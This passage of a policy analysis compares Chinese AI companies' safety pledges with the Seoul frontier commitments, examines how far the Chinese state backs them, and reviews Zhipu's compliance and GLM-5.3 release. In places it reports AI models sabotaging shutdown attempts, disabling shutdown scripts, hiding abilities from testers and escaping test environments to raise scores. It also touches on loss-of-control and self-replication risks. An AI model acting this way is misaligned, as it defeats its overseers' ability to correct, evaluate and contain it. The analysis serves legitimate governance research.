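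Chinese signatories promised to "proactively disclose" their safety measures, and a company that did this thoroughly might produce something close to the safety framework that the Seoul text asks of companies. But Concordia AI pointed out in early 2025 that the domestic pledge had no timeline, whereas the Seoul signatories' deadline was the Paris summit. A Chinese company that had disclosed nothing by then would not have missed a deadline under the domestic pledge.

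### Additions in the Chinese pledge

Two of the six Chinese points, on data security and infrastructure, have no close counterpart in the Seoul text. Under the data security point, companies promise to detect data poisoning (the planting of false or harmful material in training data), encrypt operational data, and stop models from leaking business secrets or users' private information. The infrastructure point covers the hardware and software on which AI systems run, and includes regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), an emergency procedure, and a plan for improvements after each incident.

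These promises are more detailed than most of the Seoul best practices, and a business deciding whether to trust a Chinese model would probably care about them more than about biological weapons. But they mainly protect the customer and the service. The Seoul signatories promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The Chinese pledge doesn't mention weights, though a company might protect them as part of its infrastructure.

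The promise on open-source releases is more relevant to frontier risk. Singer noted that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were especially competitive in open-source models. A company cannot recall open weights once it has released them, and users can remove the safeguards, so precautions have to come before release. Signatories promise "appropriate" measures, but the pledge does not define them. A company could comply by testing whether users can easily remove a model's refusals, or by attaching a licence that forbids misuse. Even so, the Seoul text has no separate promise on open-source releases, although Meta, a signatory, promoted its own open models in the same announcement.

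The Chinese pledge also covers more models because, unlike the Seoul text, it makes no exception for models that trail the frontier. Its promises are weaker, but they still apply to a company that falls behind.

### The 2025 revision

The 2025 commitments framework left the first five points almost unchanged. The sixth, on frontier research, gained a promise to assess the risk of people misusing AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse "in high-risk scenarios". *Frontier Safety Policies* calls this a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. That reading is fair, since the Seoul text also addresses misuse, but the Chinese drafters named no weapon, field or level of harm, so the clause could equally cover fraud or deepfakes.

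A new seventh point commits companies to take part in international dialogues on AI safety and to share what they learn about identifying, assessing and reducing risks. This brings the pledge closer to the Seoul promise to work towards information sharing. The point also covers popular science, skills training and narrowing the gap in AI access between countries, which have little to do with restraint.

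In December 2024 the companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and in embodied AI, which operates robots and other machines. This was the pledge's closest reference to the fear that an AI system might escape its developers' control, and Concordia AI had singled out the section containing it as notably in line with international priorities. The 2025 revision dropped the phrase and both examples, which moved the pledge further from the Seoul text on loss of control, although the revision brought it closer on misuse by people.

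The companies no longer promise to study loss of control, and CnAISDA's release describes the additions but not this deletion. Little can be inferred from this, because official Chinese interest in the subject was growing at the time. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, made preventing loss of control a principle of its updated AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. CAICT's 2026 report discusses experiments in which OpenAI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. The drafters may have wanted a shorter text or assumed that "frontier fields" covered the subject.

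The preambles also differ. The English version says self-discipline helps companies gain the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version refers only to 社会信任, the trust of society. This weakens the evidence from the similar English line in the December 2024 commitments, because the drafters may have meant that message mainly for English readers.

Five more companies have signed since December 2024, but it is unclear which text they signed, and neither text would oblige them to stop. CAICT counts 22 signatories to the original pledge, while *Frontier Safety Policies* reports that the five new companies signed the revised one.

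### Duties that Chinese companies already had

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to register public chatbots and image generators. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The company has to show that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

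Concordia AI says the process resembles licensing. The developer tests its model against a bank of questions, regulators test it themselves before launch, and both the provincial and national authorities must approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had been through the process. The promise to test models before release largely repeated what developers already had to do.

Much of the data security point also repeated existing duties. The Interim Measures rest on earlier laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China* shows. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on a draft of the more detailed requirements, traces the rules on the sources of training data to Article 7 of the Measures. The infrastructure point was only partly new. In February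 2024, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) already called for a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain behind a model. The promises of penetration tests and improvements after incidents look more specific than that.

Chinese rules may also explain why the pledge leaves out one of Seoul's best practices, the promise to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. China already had official guidelines on labelling such content, so the omission probably made little practical difference.

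Many of the signatories knew these rules well because they were helping to write the next version. The China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 had contributed to the national standard that developed from the February 2024 requirements. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Baidu, Ant Group, iFlytek and units of Alibaba and Huawei among the drafting organisations. The standard took effect in November 2025. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, covering 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values listed first.

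The China Media Project infers that signatories probably understood "safety" in the pledge in this political sense. It tested this by asking three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's recommended some but added similar praise. The test shows what the approval process rewards, but it is weaker evidence about the pledge, whose testing clause does not mention political content. CAICT's 2026 report describes red-teaming as a search for security holes from an attacker's point of view, and it discusses tests for models that hide dangerous chemical or biological abilities. Although CAICT wrote the report more than a year after drafting the pledge, these passages are hard to reconcile with a purely political idea of safety.

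Other parts of the pledge go beyond the law. The Interim Measures do not cover research and development, or business applications that are not offered to the public. The companies' promises have no such limits, so they extend to models that a company uses internally or sells only abroad. The open-source promise probably goes beyond the law too, since *Frontier Safety Policies* cites a paper in Science that lists exemptions for open-source AI among the pillars of Chinese regulation. The promise to tell the public about a model's risks is also more useful to foreigners than a filing that only Chinese regulators see. The research promise also appears to be new, but it is so loosely worded that almost any published paper would satisfy it.

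The pledge was less specific about severe risks than an official document from ten months earlier. Under the February 2024 requirements, developers were to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. This instruction set no threshold and did not require anyone to stop, but it named the dangers that the Seoul text was meant to address. The 17 companies' pledge mentioned only one of them, loss of control, and only in general terms.

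Western companies' promises deserve the same scrutiny, because some Seoul signatories promised what they were already doing. Anthropic had published a policy with thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI had adopted one later that year, so the Seoul text required less change from them than from Zhipu, which had published nothing similar. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, so American companies too would commit to little new by repeating that part of the Seoul promise.

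The Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul text most closely on testing, where Chinese companies had the least left to concede because Chinese law in 2024 already covered most of the testing they promised. By contrast, no American federal law at the time required a company to stop at a threshold.

### Why the thresholds are missing

Singer suggested that the Chinese pledge may lack the thresholds because Beijing wanted growth and feared seeming to overregulate. He linked that fear to worries about the lasting effects of the crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. He did not cite anyone involved in the drafting.

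Some later evidence supports him. The growth campaign intensified in August 2025, when China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI throughout the economy. CAICT's 2026 report opens with that policy and treats unsolved safety problems as a serious obstacle to AI's benefits. It also describes how attention worldwide has shifted from broad risks to those that hold back industrial use. A body with this view of safety would be more likely to write promises that help companies sell AI than one that could keep a product off the market.

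But the Chinese government did keep other restrictions. Officials can still refuse to let a chatbot launch, and the new national standard sets numerical limits for the tests. These limits cover prohibited content, not a model's ability to help build a weapon, so *Frontier Safety Policies* goes too far in taking them as evidence that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capabilities. The limits do show that Beijing accepts the burden of strict rules when it cares enough about the risk, so the missing thresholds may have as much to do with priorities as with growth.

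Chinese institutions could also discuss thresholds for severe risks openly. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that crosses one can face restrictions on further development or release. The same laboratory helped to present the 2025 commitments framework that month, so at least one of the institutions involved already had a Chinese example to draw on for a clause on thresholds. CAICT now advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's framework as an example. Publishing advice is easier than getting 17 companies to sign a promise, but CAICT gave this advice while the growth campaign was at full strength.

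The three Chinese companies on the Seoul list accepted thresholds, which also counts against Singer's explanation. If officials thought thresholds would hurt growth, they apparently did not stop these start-ups from promising them abroad. Officials may have objected less to a few companies signing a foreign text than to a state-guided alliance making the same promise at home.

The list of signatories suggests a simpler explanation for the missing thresholds. CAICT needed a text that a telecoms operator, a facial recognition company and DeepSeek could all sign. Thresholds for biological weapons would have meant little to most signatories, whereas nearly all of them handle data and run infrastructure. This explanation is compatible with Singer's, and no public evidence shows which mattered more. A pledge written only for developers of frontier models would help to show this, because if it also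 lacked thresholds, the variety of signatories could not be the reason.

### How far "matching" is accurate

"Matching" fairly describes the procedures. Both groups of companies promised to put people in charge of safety, manage risks throughout development, test models before release and publish the models' limits. The Chinese companies promised more than the Seoul signatories on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Singer's view that the Seoul text inspired the Chinese one is plausible given the similar wording, but that alone can't show that the companies were responding to Western restraint.

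The Chinese pledge is not reciprocal on restraint itself. If the drafters had aimed to match what Western companies gave up, the promise to stop is the clause one would most expect them to include, but they left it out twice. This fits the other-motives reading better, because the pledge follows the Seoul text where that suits Chinese regulators and customers and omits the promise most likely to delay a product. The cheap-talk reading is weaker because outsiders can check some of the promises, such as the one to publish models' risks.

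A Chinese company could therefore comply fully with the December 2024 commitments without showing that it was willing to hold back a dangerous model. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese signatories that have promised to hold one back, which they did by signing the Seoul commitments.

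## Whether the Chinese state stood behind the pledges

A company's pledge is evidence about China only to the extent that the Chinese state stood behind it. People who call the pledges "state-sanctioned" may mean any of four things. The state may permit a pledge, which means that officials know about it and don't stop it. It may endorse the pledge by supporting it in public. It may organise the pledge by having state bodies write the text and recruit the companies. Or it may order companies to comply and punish those that don't. Companies may behave the same way in all four cases, but only the threat of punishment would keep them complying after they had lost interest.

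No Chinese authority is publicly known to have ordered any company to sign or keep either pledge. The two pledges differ in the other three kinds of state involvement.

| Pledge | Permission | Endorsement | Organisation | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments: Zhipu, May 2024 | Likely, but no approval is public | None known | British and South Korean governments | None known |
| Seoul commitments: MiniMax and 01.AI, February 2025 | Likely, but no approval is public | None known | UK government added them to the list | None known |
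| December 2024 commitments | Yes | Implied by MIIT's link to the AIIA | CAICT, through the AIIA | None known |
| 2025 commitments framework | Yes | Officials spoke at the launch event | CAICT, with CnAISDA | None known |

### The Seoul signatures

Foreign governments organised the pledges at Seoul, and of the Chinese companies approached, only Zhipu signed, accepting the principle of risk thresholds. On 22 May 2024, the day after Zhipu signed, 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the statement as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The signatories would try to agree when a model's abilities posed severe risks, for example by helping someone to acquire a biological weapon or by evading human oversight. China did not sign,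 although its officials attended the summit and joined that day's discussions.

China's absence doesn't prove that it objected to thresholds. The UK government gives no reason for it, and China has traditionally preferred to discuss such matters at the United Nations. But China had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the previous summit in the series, so the venue alone doesn't fully explain its absence. Governments were also asked to do more under the Seoul statement than under the Bletchley Declaration.

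There is no public evidence that Zhipu sought or received official approval to sign. Singer describes the approach to Chinese companies without mentioning any role for the Chinese government. Officials almost certainly knew about the signature, since they were at the same summit. Zhipu's chief executive also drew attention to it at a Beijing conference a few weeks later, which he is unlikely to have done if he had expected it to cause trouble. This makes official permission likely, at least after the fact, but it doesn't show whether anyone in government approved the signature beforehand.

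If Chinese companies needed state clearance to sign, Zhipu's signature would be some evidence about official policy, and the companies that didn't sign may have been refused clearance. Otherwise, signing or not signing was each company's own business decision.

No official approval of MiniMax's or 01.AI's signature is public either, but they took less of a political risk. They had already signed the AIIA's pledge, and Concordia AI reported that one of China's seven top officials had warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. Their names went on the Seoul list just before the Paris summit, where CnAISDA was about to launch. The timing is compatible with official encouragement, but also with two start-ups wanting good publicity there.

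American signatories had clearer support from their own government in May 2024. The United States signed the ministerial statement, and the White House had organised company pledges the year before. That support did not last. President Trump rescinded the main US executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and at the Paris summit Vice President Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as Singer and colleagues recount.

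### How the ministry, the think tank and the alliance are connected

The December 2024 commitments came out of a chain of three bodies, with MIIT at the top. CAICT sits inside the ministry. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) says that CAICT sets out MIIT's views on current issues and contributes to policy and legislation. CAICT leads the AIIA, and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance.

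The AIIA had more than 500 members by 2021, most of them large companies that did not specialise in AI. With CAICT, it runs working groups on safety, ethics and law that include companies, universities and government-affiliated think tanks. When the alliance issues a pledge, CAICT, the ministry's think tank, manages the text and the alliance supplies the companies. Singer calls the ministry's backing "implicit", which seems right because the evidence for it is this institutional connection and not a published decision by the minister.

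CAICT also had some influence over the companies it asked to sign. By March 2024 it had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take these tests largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps sell products. A company that values its relationship with the tester has a reason to sign the tester's pledge even without an order. This makes the 17 signatures weaker evidence of what each company believed, but better evidence that someone in MIIT's system wanted the pledge to exist.

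CAICT was interested in the subject before Seoul. In October 2023 the AIIA announced a project on aligning general-purpose AI with human values. In March 2024, two months before the summit, CAICT and Concordia AI asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks, including red-teaming, security for model weights and "responsible extension plans". Elmgren and Guest take the last of these to mean policies like Anthropic's, with commitments that apply once a risk threshold is reached. CAICT therefore knew about thresholds when it prepared a pledge without them. The Seoul text may well have supplied some of the wording, as Singer thinks, but CAICT already knew the ideas.

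### AIIA pledges as forerunners of regulation

Singer makes the strongest claim for the pledge's official importance. He says the AIIA's recommendations and self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 foreshadowed China's rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and deepfakes (2022). The dates fit, but the link between the pledge and the rules is loose. Elmgren and Guest describe the 2019 pledge as setting out high-level principles, such as that AI should "enhance well-being" and operate safely and controllably. Almost any later rule on AI would be consistent with these principles. The deepfake regulation requires conspicuous labels on synthetic content, which nobody could have predicted from a principle about well-being. The working groups' recommendations may have been more specific, and Singer gives them more of the credit, but he doesn't say which of them reappeared in the regulations.

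The rules could also plausibly have come from a concern for "content security", meaning that AI should not undermine the party's control of information. In their later paper, Singer and colleagues write that this seemed to be the immediate priority of Chinese policymakers in those years. A government with that concern had reason to regulate recommendation algorithms and deepfakes whether or not an industry alliance had published a pledge.

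In 2019, companies also made a more practical promise to help write the standards that would put the principles into effect. Similarly, 10 of the 2024 signatories contributed to the national standard on generative AI. This supports a more modest version of Singer's claim: the AIIA brings together many of the companies that help write China's detailed rules, but its pledges are a poor guide to what those rules will contain.

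Two years later, the December 2024 commitments have no obvious successor in law. The closest is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with other bodies in May 2026. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks.

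The 17 companies had promised to study uncontrollable elements in agents, and the subject appeared in official guidelines within a year and a half. But CAICT had already dropped that promise in July 2025, and the regulator hadn't needed the AIIA to raise the issue. A framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, three months before the pledge, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

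Even if Singer is right about the forerunner effect, the December 2024 commitments contain no promise to stop at a threshold, so a law based on them would not contain one either.

### CnAISDA and the July 2025 launch

The revised pledge had a more official setting than the original. CnAISDA presented it at the World AI Conference's first main session specifically on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). The session included speeches by Wu Wei, executive vice mayor of Shanghai, and Huo Fupeng, director of a centre for innovation-driven development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Yu Xiaohui then released the text with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second MIIT research institute.

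Huo told the session that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official. According to its summary of the two speeches, both men called for international coordination on safety, but the summary includes no comment from either on the company pledge. Their presence therefore endorsed the event and CnAISDA, and only indirectly what the companies had signed.

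More senior people were at the conference for other purposes. Premier Li Qiang opened it, and the science minister and a vice foreign minister addressed a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that included joint safety testing. Concordia AI doubted the plan's practical effect because the central government had neither issued it directly nor named anyone to carry it out. The pledge had slightly firmer arrangements for implementation, since CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure, testing and verification.

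CnAISDA could do little to enforce the pledge because it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Its members include universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups inside MIIT, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues point out that the UK's institute, by contrast, began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

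The comparison is a little unfair, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and some of CnAISDA's members test models for dangerous abilities. But CnAISDA did not have the job of checking whether signatories kept their commitments.

It is also unclear which part of the government supported CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might be the NDRC rather than one of the ministries more often involved in AI rules, and Huo's speech a month later fits that suggestion. If they are right, the 2025 text had support from two parts of the bureaucracy, with MIIT's think tank running the pledge and the NDRC supporting the network that presented it.

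At its launch in Paris, CnAISDA made a statement that went further, at least in English, than the pledge it presented five months later. Singer and colleagues reproduce the statement in both languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Both versions call for scientific consensus on red lines, but the pledge contained no red lines in either language.

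CnAISDA may since have lost some of its importance. At the same conference in 2025, China proposed an international body that became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that this body would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. WAICO was established in Shanghai in July 2026. When China proposed it, the stated aims were to share the benefits of AI, narrow gaps in access and coordinate governance, so it is not an obvious body to take on a pledge about dangerous models.

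### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is much closer than the pledge to the company safety frameworks called for in the Seoul commitments. It sets out how developers of general-purpose models should identify severe risks, set thresholds, test their models against those thresholds and reduce any risk they find.

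The framework sets early warning indicators, which show that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, and red lines, which the model should not cross. These thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory also published a technical report on tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed these thresholds. Concordia AI calls the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose AI, but it co-wrote the framework and so is not a neutral judge.

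The state's backing for the laboratory doesn't show that it backs the laboratory's red lines. The laboratory exists mainly to support China's AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs, and developers are free to ignore its guide. The closest thing to official praise came from Huo, who cited the laboratory's "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability, as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. A company could fully agree with that principle without accepting any point at which it had to stop.

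### Statements by Xi, regulators and lawmakers

China's top leaders called for AI safety oversight before the companies signed the December 2024 commitments. A Communist Party meeting in July 2024 listed oversight alongside measures for public safety problems such as pandemics, but the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In April 2025, a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented" risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

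Xi repeated those measures on 17 July 2026, in his first in-person speech at the World AI Conference. In the English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he adds laws and regulations to the list and says that AI must always remain under human control. Near the end, he calls for constantly refined measures to "forestall loss of control".

That last phrase attracted the most attention. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati wrote that it was Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, though in January he had raised it about future technologies in general. She was not sure that he meant, as foreign safety researchers do, a system that pursues its own ends against its developers' wishes. Chinese officials also use "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity or a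 preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control as preserving human judgement.

The speech is good evidence that the subject has reached the top of the Chinese system, but poor evidence of support for the company pledges, which Xi did not mention. He also did not mention CnAISDA, although he listed several other Chinese contributions to AI governance. He gave no threshold at which a Chinese developer should hold a model back, but this omission means less than it would in a regulation, because one would not expect technical thresholds in an opening address to foreign dignitaries. His most specific promises were about aid, including 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

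Regulators have been more specific. On 14 September 2026 the standards committee TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Framework 3.0) under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The first version, from 2024, treated loss of control as a possibility that could not be ruled out, and the second, from 2025, added the scenario of a sudden leap in intelligence. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that this may take its development beyond human prediction and control.

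The committee also says some models have reportedly disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from testers, and broken out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. These behaviors are much closer to the concerns behind the Seoul commitments than anything in the AIIA's pledge is. TC260 calls for research into shared principles for catastrophic AI risks, and it includes industry self-discipline in governance, alongside government regulation and public oversight. But it also says promoting innovation is the first priority.

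The Chinese notice for Framework 3.0 credits a standards committee working under a regulator's guidance. China Daily's English-language article *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) instead attributed the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes it easy to mistake for a stronger commitment than it is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version was not binding but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

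Elmgren and Guest found that when TC260 began turning its February 2024 safety requirements into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft dropped the passage on long-term risks. This is only one case, but it suggests that warnings about severe risks in Chinese advisory documents may not carry over into binding rules.

A national AI law would take that step, and officials have promised progress on one several times in 2026. The justice minister said in March that China would speed up research into AI legislation that year, and a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting much the same in August. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-tech department, said China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. Caixin reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

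There are reasons to expect a slow process. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a pattern of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. One such amendment endorsed both AI development and safety but put no new duty on developers. A comprehensive law could easily concentrate on data, copyright and consumer protection, and none of the officials said it would require thresholds.

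### Why MIIT's backing is not a leadership decision

MIIT, whose think tank ran the company pledges, is one of several bodies that shape Chinese AI policy, and probably not the strongest. The Carnegie Endowment calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC guided all three versions of the safety framework and led the guidelines on agents, while the NDRC announced the plans for a comprehensive law. An American official who took the AIIA's text as China's position would be relying on a ministry whose main job is to help industry grow.

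CAICT's staff can also hold views that the minister they work under has never considered, and state-affiliated experts don't all agree. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In February 2026, five months before Xi's speech, CAICT added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This was useful work, but adding test questions to a benchmark doesn't commit the state to anything.

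The company pledges have never been through any procedure comparable to a formal state decision such as the ratification of an international agreement. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the standing committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO, which commits China to other governments. At the same meeting, the committee removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. Xinhua gave no reason, and nothing connects his removal with AI safety, but it shows that a ministry's support depends on people whom the leadership can replace.

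MIIT's involvement still has some value because it gives signatories a reason to answer when CAICT asks what they have done. Xi's speech should make it easier for CAICT to ask for more. A ministry can also start an initiative before the leadership has decided its position, which may be how the pledge came about. But no senior Chinese leader is publicly known to have endorsed either pledge by name, so Beijing could let both lapse without breaking a commitment of its own.

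## Whether Zhipu and the other Chinese signatories kept the Seoul commitments

Most of the Seoul promises concern internal company work that outsiders never see. The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all promised to publish one by the Paris summit of February 2025.

### Published safety frameworks

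None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, when the first version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared. AI Frontiers had reported the same a month earlier and called compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" worldwide. According to *Frontier Safety Policies*, eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish. The wording could mean eight besides the three Chinese companies, but the paper also counts 12 that had published by December 2025, so the eight must be the three Chinese companies and five others.

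About seven in ten non-Chinese signatories therefore kept this promise, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. With so few Chinese companies, chance could explain the gap, though not easily. If the eight signatories that did not keep the promise were picked at random from all 20, they would include all three Chinese companies about one time in 20.

The gap may reflect resources more than nationality. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their pledges to the US government. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share safety information: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. No Chinese company belongs to it. Even if all six members published a Seoul framework, at least six of the 11 other non-Chinese signatories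 did too, so membership explains only part of the difference.

Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also had the excuse of joining three days before the deadline, but that could justify a delay of a few months at most.

Their position in December 2026 is less certain. The conference version of *Frontier Safety Policies*, from June 2026, repeats the finding about the Chinese companies, but its count of published frameworks stops in December 2025. Zhipu had an obvious chance to mention a framework in August 2026, when it published Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the download page for its flagship model. The page contains long tables of test scores but no thresholds and no mention of a framework. For MiniMax and 01.AI, the 2025 count remains the best evidence. If neither has published a framework since, all three companies are now 22 months late.

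The end of 2025 is the fairest date for comparing Chinese and American companies, because California's law has since made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and European rules also push developers of the most capable models to write frameworks. Chinese law does not require them, so a framework from Zhipu would still be voluntary and would reveal more about the company than a new American one does.

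### Changes to Western frameworks

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to it. Anthropic, for example, has both acted on a threshold in its policy and withdrawn a promise. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds, so as a precaution it strengthened its protections against theft of the model's weights and against misuse. Outsiders could compare its conduct with its promise because Anthropic had written down in advance what it would do.

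Nine months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development. METR, an evaluation group, had helped Anthropic develop the original policy. Its policy director worried that abandoning "binary thresholds" could lead to a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises in steps too small to set off an alarm.

Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but the pause was close to the centre of what it had promised at Seoul. A strict critic could say that Anthropic published its framework on time and later removed some of the restraints. The critic could not say the same of Zhipu, which never published any restraints to remove, so Anthropic's retreat is easier to see.

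The White House commitments, which are older than the Seoul ones, give broader evidence of how Western companies behave. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had kept them. Ten of the 16 also signed at Seoul. The average score was 53%, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

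These scores are probably too low, because companies got no credit for work they did without publishing evidence of it. Zhipu's engineers may well likewise follow internal limits that nobody outside the company has seen. That wouldn't excuse the missing framework, though, because Zhipu promised to publish one.

### The GLM-5.3 release

Zhipu's handling of its two main models of summer 2026 shows more about its conduct than the missing document does. It released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, found no results from Zhipu on the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

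Zhipu was more cautious with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would withhold the weights from the public for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

Zhipu later wrote on the download page that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". This can't have been a complete surprise, because the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu wanted a model that could discover flaws, but the model's ability to turn them into working attacks grew more than Zhipu had intended. On ExploitGym, which tests this ability with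 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, while GLM-5.2 had solved 39. The improvement came entirely from further training of the same base model.

#### Whether GLM-5.3 counts as a frontier model

Zhipu could argue that GLM-5.3 trails the frontier and so falls outside the Seoul promises. The test scores give this argument some support. On an index of nine evaluations run by the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the leading American models at finding known flaws, but the American models solved about twice as many of the ExploitGym tasks.

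Outside measurements of GLM-5.2 also show a lag. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

Zhipu would have trouble using this defence, however, because it markets GLM-5.3 to customers as a frontier model and can't reasonably tell governments otherwise. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), drawing on the company's published figures, placed the model at the same level as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also be odd to exempt a model from the Seoul commitments over a few points on an index when Zhipu itself considered it dangerous enough to delay.

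#### The partners' tests

Outside groups helped Zhipu test the model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Their tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

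The result is impressive, but it mainly shows that the model was good at finding flaws in other people's software. A test of whether the model was safe to release would measure how much it helped an attacker and how well its safeguards worked. The partners may have studied this too, but Zhipu gives no such results on the download page.

The named partners also weren't fully independent, since Tencent is an investor in Zhipu and Tsinghua incubated the company. All of them are Chinese, which is understandable because American companies have good legal reasons to be careful with Zhipu while it is on the US Entity List. AI Frontiers wrote of another listed Chinese institution, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, that the list doesn't prohibit non-commercial contact but is sure to have a chilling effect. The Seoul text doesn't require foreign testers, and a competent Chinese security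 company could test the model as well as anyone. But foreign governments couldn't check the model themselves until the weights were available.

#### What Zhipu held back

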